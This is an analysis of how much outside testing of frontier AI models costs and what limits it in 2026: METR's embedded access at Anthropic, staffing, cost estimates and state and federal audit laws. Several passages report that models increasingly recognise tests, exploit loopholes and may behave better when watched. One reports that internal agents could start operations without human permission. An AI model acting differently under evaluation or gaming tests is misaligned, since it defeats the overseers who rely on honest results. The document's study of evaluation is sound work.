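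METR could therefore draw a broader conclusion than a test of one model would support. It judged that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small operation without human permission, but could not keep a large one hidden from an active investigation. METR told its donors that the depth of access had let it state this without the caveats that earlier projects needed. Even with good access, it did not publish the report until 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment window closed.

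In the other case, Anthropic let METR staff work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for them. The six METR employees based at Anthropic have roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to the resident examiners who work inside large banks. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture.

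Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic can require redactions within categories agreed beforehand, and decides what falls within them. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures as examples of these categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

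These rules soon had a large effect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. In the spring report, by contrast, METR had said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

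METR therefore learned more in the autumn, but the public could check less of what it learned. That may be hard to avoid, because the best evidence of how fast a company's research is moving is often what its rivals would most like to know. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, but readers have to take more of them on trust, which makes METR's independence more important.

Deeper access also takes more staff. METR employed 35 people in August, so six people are 17% of its staff. Placing six inside each of the four companies in the spring assessment would take 24, more than two-thirds of the total. METR might recruit for these posts more easily than for others, but if every developer offered full access tomorrow, it would soon be short of staff.

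METR is publishing fewer reports on individual models because it has moved to broader work, not because its capacity has collapsed. It published nine such reports in 2025 and only two so far in 2026, but in 2026 it also completed four reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports, the two three-week projects on monitoring and the two company assessments. METR considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising for misalignment risks than testing each model at launch.

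### Tests that no longer give clear answers

More time and better access help only if the tests work. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected. They also report that in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

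METR has since reported the same problem in its own work. On 16 November, METR's *Notes* described a study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, which found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. Four days later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to automating AI research were getting harder to measure. They tested models that were already public, so lack of pre-release access was not the cause.

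Test tasks become too easy as models improve. METR said in January that it was working on harder ones. In the spring, outside critics asked in *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* whether hiring, priorities or something else had kept METR from adding more tasks that take a person between 16 hours and five days. METR's November update includes much longer tasks than the original collection.

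More money can pay for people to attempt longer tasks, but hiring more people doesn't shorten any single attempt. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of skilled work, which costs $400,000 at $1,000 a day. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, the rate given in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), tasks equally demanding for the models a year later would take people 256 hours each. The cost would rise to $3.2 million, which a large donor could cover, but each attempt would occupy one person for more than six working weeks.

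Tasks without a clear right answer are even harder to evaluate. In the November update, METR tests whether models can design AI evaluations and judge philosophical arguments, and it needs people to assess the results. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. These tasks matter because success on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to real work. OpenAI found that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks, which were easier to do and to check.

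If AI could design good tests, it would relieve the shortages of specialists and tasks, but it can't yet. METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But they rated the attempts of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so this limit may not last long.

Evaluators also use different methods. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, has said this makes their results hard to compare. She also pointed out that a model with better software around it can outperform a stronger model, so testing a model alone may understate what users can do with it. Reproducing someone else's result may require the model's weights, the numbers that define it, which most leading developers keep secret.

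### Which limit is binding

For a given kind of evaluation, the number that an evaluator can complete in a year is roughly the smallest of three quantities:

evaluations = min(budget ÷ cost of each, staff time ÷ staff time for each, number of models it can test for long enough)

An evaluator with money for 20 evaluations, staff for 12 and adequate access to six models completes six. Doubling its budget would not change that. Access to ten more models would raise the number only to 12, because of the staff limit. Method is not in the formula because it affects how much people can learn from each evaluation.

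| Constraint | What would show that it is binding | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | An evaluator has the staff, access and tests it needs, but runs them only after a new grant | Probable at universities, doubtful at METR |
| People | An evaluator with money in hand turns down access or postpones projects because nobody is free | METR studies fewer questions than it would like |
| Access | Testing stops or expands when a developer changes its terms, while budget and staff stay the same | Anthropic's pause, and METR's assessment of four developers |
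| Time | The same team completes more of its planned tests when it gets more days with a model | Axios's unnamed testers, with no published comparison |
| Method | More runs, staff and days leave the answer as uncertain as before | METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol |

Time and access are hard to separate, because testers have access only during the testing window. A developer could find out which one is limiting testers by raising the usage cap without lengthening the window. If testers then finished, the cap had been the limit, but if they still had many transcripts to review, they needed more days or more reviewers.

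METR's new funding offers a good test of whether a lack of money limits testing. METR announced on 14 August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, nearly nine times what it spent in 2024. Spread over three years, that would be $24 million a year, above the $20 million of spending assumed in the high estimate for 2026. If METR's output grows roughly in line with its spending, money was probably holding it back. Unfilled posts and a growing bank balance would suggest a shortage of staff instead, and staff waiting for developers to grant access would suggest that access was the limit. METR's experience would be weak evidence about smaller groups, which have no comparable funding.

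### Reasons to stress some limits and play down others

Evaluators depend on donors, customers and developers, and each relationship gives them a reason to describe their problems selectively. Those that need grants have reason to emphasise cost, and those that need early access have reason to be polite about the companies that provide it. That may be why the bluntest criticism of this dependence in Axios's story came from someone who had left METR. METR called the June evaluation "an excellent step forward" in the same note in which it disclosed OpenAI's right to block some of METR's conclusions.

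Commercial interests can also affect these accounts. Hobbhahn's view that release is no longer the main danger point is reasonable, but it also suits his company, which sells software for monitoring AI agents in use. Solaiman stressed that access is of little use without expertise on the same day that Anthropic announced it was in early talks with Hugging Face about evaluation work. Anthropic has an obvious interest in its arrangement with METR looking generous. It also plans to propose, by 15 December, how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators, and those terms would apply to the people who assess Anthropic.

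Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. METR's founder told a reporter in August that the organisation could raise the money it needed, which a charity has little reason to say if it isn't true. METR also admitted that it had no robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the measurement it is best known for. Both admissions suggest that money is not METR's main constraint. Complaints about short testing windows are harder to judge, because testers have reason to exaggerate the problem, to excuse incomplete work, but also to keep quiet about it, for fear of losing access to the next model.

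## Estimates of what adequate testing would cost

There seems to be no published estimate of what it would cost to test frontier AI adequately worldwide. Two American think tanks have budgeted for a larger version of the US government's testing centre, and we can estimate a workload from the duties in new audit laws. All these estimates are small compared with what developers spend on computing.

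### An enlarged American centre

The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an expanded centre called CAISI+, which would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. If the set-up cost is spread over five years, the total is $98 million to $210 million a year. The author was a fellow in a six-month, part-time policy programme, so the figures are a starting point for discussion more than an engineering estimate.

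Testing is one of three functions planned for CAISI+, which would also warn the president about AI emergencies, and carry out and fund research on making AI reliable and secure. Under the memo's plan, 40% to 60% of staff would work in technical research, which includes evaluation, and 25% to 35% in security operations, which includes red-teaming and assessing whether models could help make weapons. If half the research staff and all the security staff worked on testing, they would make up 45% to 65% of the workforce. The same shares of the centre's running costs would be $30 million to $101 million a year.

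The memo calls for 80 to 150 technical staff. At $350,000 each, they would cost $28 million to $52.5 million a year, or between a third and two-fifths of the running costs. The rest would have to cover other staff, research, computing and a very secure building.

That building probably accounts for most of the set-up cost, because the centre would need few chips. The memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough for evaluation, whereas Meta used 16,000 to train Llama 3.1 405B. At an assumed $40,000 each, 512 chips would cost about $20 million, or 7% to 13% of the set-up budget.

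The centre would need such tight security because some tests require a copy of the model's weights, which foreign governments might try to steal, and other tests use secret information about nuclear weapons. The memo therefore proposes a site that has no connection to outside networks and meets the highest level of RAND's security scale. It also cites the consulting firm Gladstone AI's view that no existing data centre or AI laboratory is secure enough, and that reaching this level will take new research. If Gladstone is right, nobody has built such a site before, and the estimated set-up cost could be far too low.

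Many tests don't need the secure site. Testers can run them over an ordinary connection to the model or, like METR at Anthropic, inside the developer's offices. The memo suggests starting with the Energy Department's classified computers. A government willing to do without its own copies of models could put off most of the set-up cost, though it would then depend on developers for access.

### A budget built from tasks

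The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that the centre would need $84 million a year to perform all the duties the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives it. A "limited" centre, with basic tests and little capacity to work with industry or other countries, would need $26 million. The centre had about $15 million in fiscal 2026.

IFP gives the cost of each group of tasks, then adds support staff and 10% for overheads. It then adds 10% of that subtotal for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. The last four amounts in the table follow from these percentages if the four task budgets cover only staff.

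| Item | Cost a year | Staff at $350,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Leadership and support staff | about $12.7 million | 36 |
| Other overheads | about $6.5 million | |
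| Contracts and grants | about $7.1 million | |
| Computing | about $5.7 million | |
| Total | $84 million | about 185 |

Computing is 7% of the budget. Developing and running evaluations costs $38.3 million before overheads, although that figure includes work on standards and on foreign countries' use of AI.

The four groups of tasks need about 149 people, almost the same as the Federation's upper figure of 150 technical staff. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because IFP consulted members of leading evaluation organisations and checked its numbers against the staffing of similar bodies such as UK AISI. That is a reasonable way to estimate the staffing of a well-funded evaluator, but it can't show how much testing would make a model safe enough to release. People who work in evaluation may also have an interest in a high estimate.

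UK AISI has had to build a series of harder cyber ranges since April, which already casts doubt on one of IFP's assumptions. IFP expects that tests, once built, can run for many years before they need major updates, so the people who build them can later move to running them. If tests need replacing after a year or two, most of the 70 people developing evaluations and standards will have to keep building new ones.

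Other assumptions may make the estimate too low. IFP describes testing for backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, as an open research problem that many more staff could usefully work on. It also assigns few people to testing general capabilities, because it thinks the industry already does that well.

Funding IFP's larger centre would barely change the ratio of evaluation spending to training spending. If three-quarters of the extra $69 million went to testing, outside evaluation worldwide would rise from about $85 million to $137 million a year. That would still be only 0.34% of the estimated $40 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic spend on R&D compute. A government could therefore fully meet IFP's standard, and critics could still correctly say that testing gets less than 1% of what training does.

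### What audit laws would require

Legislators have begun to specify how often outsiders must check developers, which gives another way to estimate how much testing is needed. The three main American measures differ considerably in how much testing they would require.

| Measure | Compliance audit | Outside assessment of risk | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Yearly from 2028 | Not required | Signed in July |
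| Massachusetts Senate proposal | Yearly | At least every 120 days | In negotiation between the two chambers |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Yearly | At least every six months, for the largest developers | In a House committee |

Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety duties on large AI developers, and the first to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law applies to companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each company must publish a safety framework, and an auditor must check whether it follows the framework and the law's other requirements. The auditor also examines the company's internal controls but doesn't have to test a model. A company could therefore pass the audit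 with little testing if its framework didn't promise more.

The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) would go much further, adding independent evaluations of a developer's models for each category of catastrophic risk. Evaluators would also assess how far the models can automate AI research and review the developer's latest risk report. They would have access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted documents, and would publish their own reports.

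Under the 120-day limit, a developer would need at least three evaluations a year, and some would need four because the proposal also requires a developer to hire an evaluator within 30 days of publishing each risk report. A developer that reported every 120 days could manage with three, but one that reported every 180 days, the longest gap allowed, would need an evaluation after each report and another in between.

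The proposal may not become law. It is part of a large economic development bill, and the House version has no AI provisions, according to Mendelsohn (2026), *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. Negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since 30 July, and it will fail if they don't agree by 5 January. The Senate text would start the evaluations on 1 January 2027, so a last-minute deal that kept this date would leave evaluators no time to recruit. Anthropic disagrees with other big technology companies over the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

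The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set two tiers of requirements for AI developers. Those with revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion over three years would need yearly compliance audits. Those with revenue above $5 billion and development spending of at least $10 billion would also need a licensed outside body to judge whether their precautions are adequate, including for models they use only internally. The bill doesn't specify how much of this work must be model testing.

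Kelley reported in August 2026 that one congressman wanted a committee session on the bill in September (*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (*US HB9925*), and Irwin thinks it is unlikely to pass in this Congress.

The bill also authorises no money for the duties it would create. Under an earlier draft, CAISI would have licensed the outside auditors, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that this draft authorised $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029 and special powers to hire experts. The current bill gives the work to a new Commerce Department official instead.

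### From legal duties to staff

None of these measures states how many people an evaluation needs. As an illustration, suppose evaluators test ten models three times a year and each evaluation takes 48 person-weeks, for example eight people working for six weeks:

10 models × 3 evaluations × 48 person-weeks = 1,440 person-weeks

If each person works 46 weeks a year, this takes about 31 people. At $350,000 each they would cost $11 million a year.

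The figure of 48 person-weeks is invented, and published accounts of real projects could support a lower or higher one. METR's standard time-horizon test takes at least one to two weeks, so three people working for two weeks would use six person-weeks. Two people spent three weeks on the review of monitoring at OpenAI, which is six person-weeks if they worked full-time. Both projects were much narrower than a full assessment of catastrophic risk.

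METR's spring assessment of four companies was broader. It took 13 weeks from start to publication, and METR hasn't published how many people worked on it. If twelve people had worked on it full-time, they would have spent about 39 person-weeks on each company.

Massachusetts would require evaluations for each developer and each type of risk, so the number of models may also be the wrong thing to count. The table assumes that six developers qualify and that four areas need testing. Three are the catastrophic risks in the Illinois law: help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks without human oversight, and escape from human control. The fourth is automated AI research.

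| Assumptions | Person-weeks a year | People | Staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 models, 3 evaluations, 6 person-weeks each | 180 | 4 | $1.4 million |
| 6 developers, 4 evaluations, 4 areas, 6 person-weeks each | 576 | 13 | $4.4 million |
| 10 models, 3 evaluations, 48 person-weeks each | 1,440 | 31 | $11.0 million |
| 6 developers, each with 6 resident evaluators, as METR has at Anthropic | 1,656 | 36 | $12.6 million |
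| 6 developers, 4 evaluations, 4 areas, 48 person-weeks each | 4,608 | 100 | $35.1 million |

The highest estimate is 25 times the lowest. Most of that range depends on how long an evaluation lasts and whether one evaluation can cover all four areas, and the Massachusetts text is unclear on both. Hiring 100 people would take at least half of the 100 to 200 evaluators now working at the five best-known outside organisations. If competition for staff doubled the cost per person, the total would be $70 million.

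These figures leave out the work of building new tests. If each area needed two new tests a year, and each took as much work as the cyber range in the earlier example, which took four people five months, building them would require 672 person-weeks, or 15 more people. All the developers could share these tests, so the cost would not rise with the number of companies. Adding those 15 people raises the highest estimate to about $40 million, close to IFP's $38.3 million for developing and running evaluations. That match depends heavily on the choice of 48 person-weeks.

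The annual average also does not account for deadlines. A common starting date could put all six developers on the same 120-day cycle. Under the most demanding assumptions, each round of evaluations takes 1,152 person-weeks. Finishing a round in four weeks, the length of METR's spring assessment window, would require 288 people. Many of them would have much less to do until the next round. With staggered deadlines, a far smaller workforce could do the same amount of testing.

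### Rules that fix a share

In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use.

A third of OpenAI's and Anthropic's estimated R&D compute spending in 2026 would be about $13.3 billion, 86 times the top of the Federation's range for running CAISI+. The proposal covers far more than testing, including research on how to build safer systems, so the $13.3 billion is not an estimate of what evaluation needs. But if even a tenth of it went to evaluation, that would be $1.3 billion a year, about 16 times what outside testing gets now.

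A budget set as a fixed share grows with the industry, and nobody has to predict which tests future models will need. It could also pay for research into new methods, which a budget based on today's tests tends to leave out.

But the share is not based on the cost of any particular work. The required sum would rise and fall with developers' spending, even if the work needed stayed the same.

Companies could also meet the target by relabelling work they already do. Training a chatbot to refuse abusive requests makes it safer and easier to sell, so a developer could reasonably call it safety work or product development. Current spending categories would be little help. The FRONTIER Act's definition, for example, combines spending on training, security and evaluation in a single total, from which a regulator could judge a company's size but not how much testing it does. OpenAI's 20% computing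 pledge was simpler but had a similar problem.

Audit laws avoid this problem by specifying the work and letting the market set the price. But a developer can look for the cheapest evaluator who meets the minimum, so a good law would need standards for the depth of testing as well as its frequency. The Massachusetts proposal leaves much of this to the state's attorney general, who would publish qualification standards for evaluators and could rate them on the rigour of their work.

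### Drug reviews and company audits

Other industries already pay for outside checks. In fiscal 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charged about $4.3 million to review a new drug application that included clinical data. Charging the same fee for ten frontier models a year would raise $43 million, or $129 million if each model were evaluated three times and the fee were charged each time.

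However, the fee is a poor guide to the total cost of testing, because it pays government scientists to review evidence from trials that the manufacturer has already run, usually at much greater expense. An equivalent fee for AI would cover an agency's review of a developer's in-house tests, but not the tests themselves. Developers also keep changing their models and may replace them within months, whereas a drug stays the same after approval. Drug regulators have an accepted method, the controlled trial, but AI evaluators still disagree about what some of their tests measure.

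Company audits are closer to what the Illinois law calls for. The largest listed companies pay their auditors tens of millions of dollars a year. At $20 million each, audits of six developers would cost $120 million, more than all outside evaluation of frontier AI costs now. But financial auditors check accounts against detailed, established rules and can recruit from a large profession. Audit fees also depend on a company's number of subsidiaries and transactions, which have little to do with how dangerous its AI models are.

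These industries offer more useful lessons about who should pay. Drug companies pay fees to the regulator, so they can't switch to a more lenient one. Listed companies pay private auditors directly, which creates a conflict of interest that American law tries to limit through a separate oversight board. The Illinois and Massachusetts measures are closer to company audits, since developers may pay the evaluator but can't make payment depend on the findings. The Massachusetts measure would also allow a common fund, if legislators financed it or the attorney general arranged pooled funding.

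Public money doesn't guarantee speed either. Irwin notes that critics often say bureaucracy and funding problems make the FDA too slow to approve drugs, and that many advocates of AI audits favour private auditors for this reason. An evaluation that took as long as a typical drug review would be useless for a model its developer expected to replace in six months.

### The case against "underfunded"

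Even if every figure for spending on outside testing is correct, that spending is not necessarily too low, because testing need not cost as much as training. A bridge inspection can be adequate even though it costs less than the bridge.

Rejecting the ratio of testing to training costs doesn't show that present budgets are adequate. The American centre has less than a fifth of the funding IFP thinks it needs, and supporters of more funding can argue from that gap without mentioning the cost of training. But the estimate depends on how many tasks the government gives the centre, and several of the tasks IFP includes have little to do with testing.

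A stronger objection is that developers may already run many of the tests that look neglected. If OpenAI and Anthropic spend 1% of their R&D compute on testing, that comes to about $400 million a year, nearly five times the outside total. IFP accepts this objection for general capabilities, but still wants the government to repeat some of the industry's tests as an independent check.

In-house spending can't fill every gap, because developers lack some of what the government has. The Federation's memo gives the example of tests that use nuclear weapons data, which a developer can't run on its ordinary computers. Developers also can't check their own results independently, so the uncounted in-house spending weakens the claim that there is too little testing more than it weakens the claim that too little of it is independent.

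AI may also cut the cost of testing. IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out why it succeeded or failed, and AI could do much of that reading. If it reduced an evaluation from 48 person-weeks to 12, the ten-model example would need eight people instead of 31. A large budget fixed today could then end up paying for work that AI will soon do for much less.

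Waiting for this has two problems. The models that make evaluators faster also make developers faster, so there may be more models to test and longer tasks to test them on. Four times as many evaluations would cancel the saving. People would also have to check the AI reviewer, which might share blind spots with the model it was reviewing, especially if the same company had trained both.

Another objection is that evaluators couldn't use much more money now. The American centre has lost several leaders in a year, and METR says it is short of people more than funds. But some capacity takes years to build. In its memo, the Federation estimates that CAISI+ would take at least 18 months to become fully operational after work begins, and warns that secure computing has a long lead time. If the need will be greater in 2028, a government has to start paying before it can use all the money well.

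Neither think tank estimates how much harm the extra testing would prevent, which is what an economist would want to know. A simple break-even calculation gives some idea of what they would have to show:

required fall in yearly probability = extra annual cost ÷ loss from the disaster

The Illinois law counts an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than $1 billion of damage. To justify IFP's extra $69 million a year, testing would have to reduce the annual probability of a $1 billion loss by 6.9 percentage points, which is a large reduction. For a $100 billion loss, it would have to reduce the probability by only 0.07 points, or about one chance in 1,450.

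The larger budget is therefore cheap to anyone who takes very large losses seriously, but people who expect AI disasters to be rare and limited can reasonably oppose it. The calculation also assumes that somebody acts on the results, because finding a dangerous ability prevents nothing if the developer releases the model anyway without better safeguards. More testing can also do harm if a clean result makes people trust a model that has learned to recognise tests.
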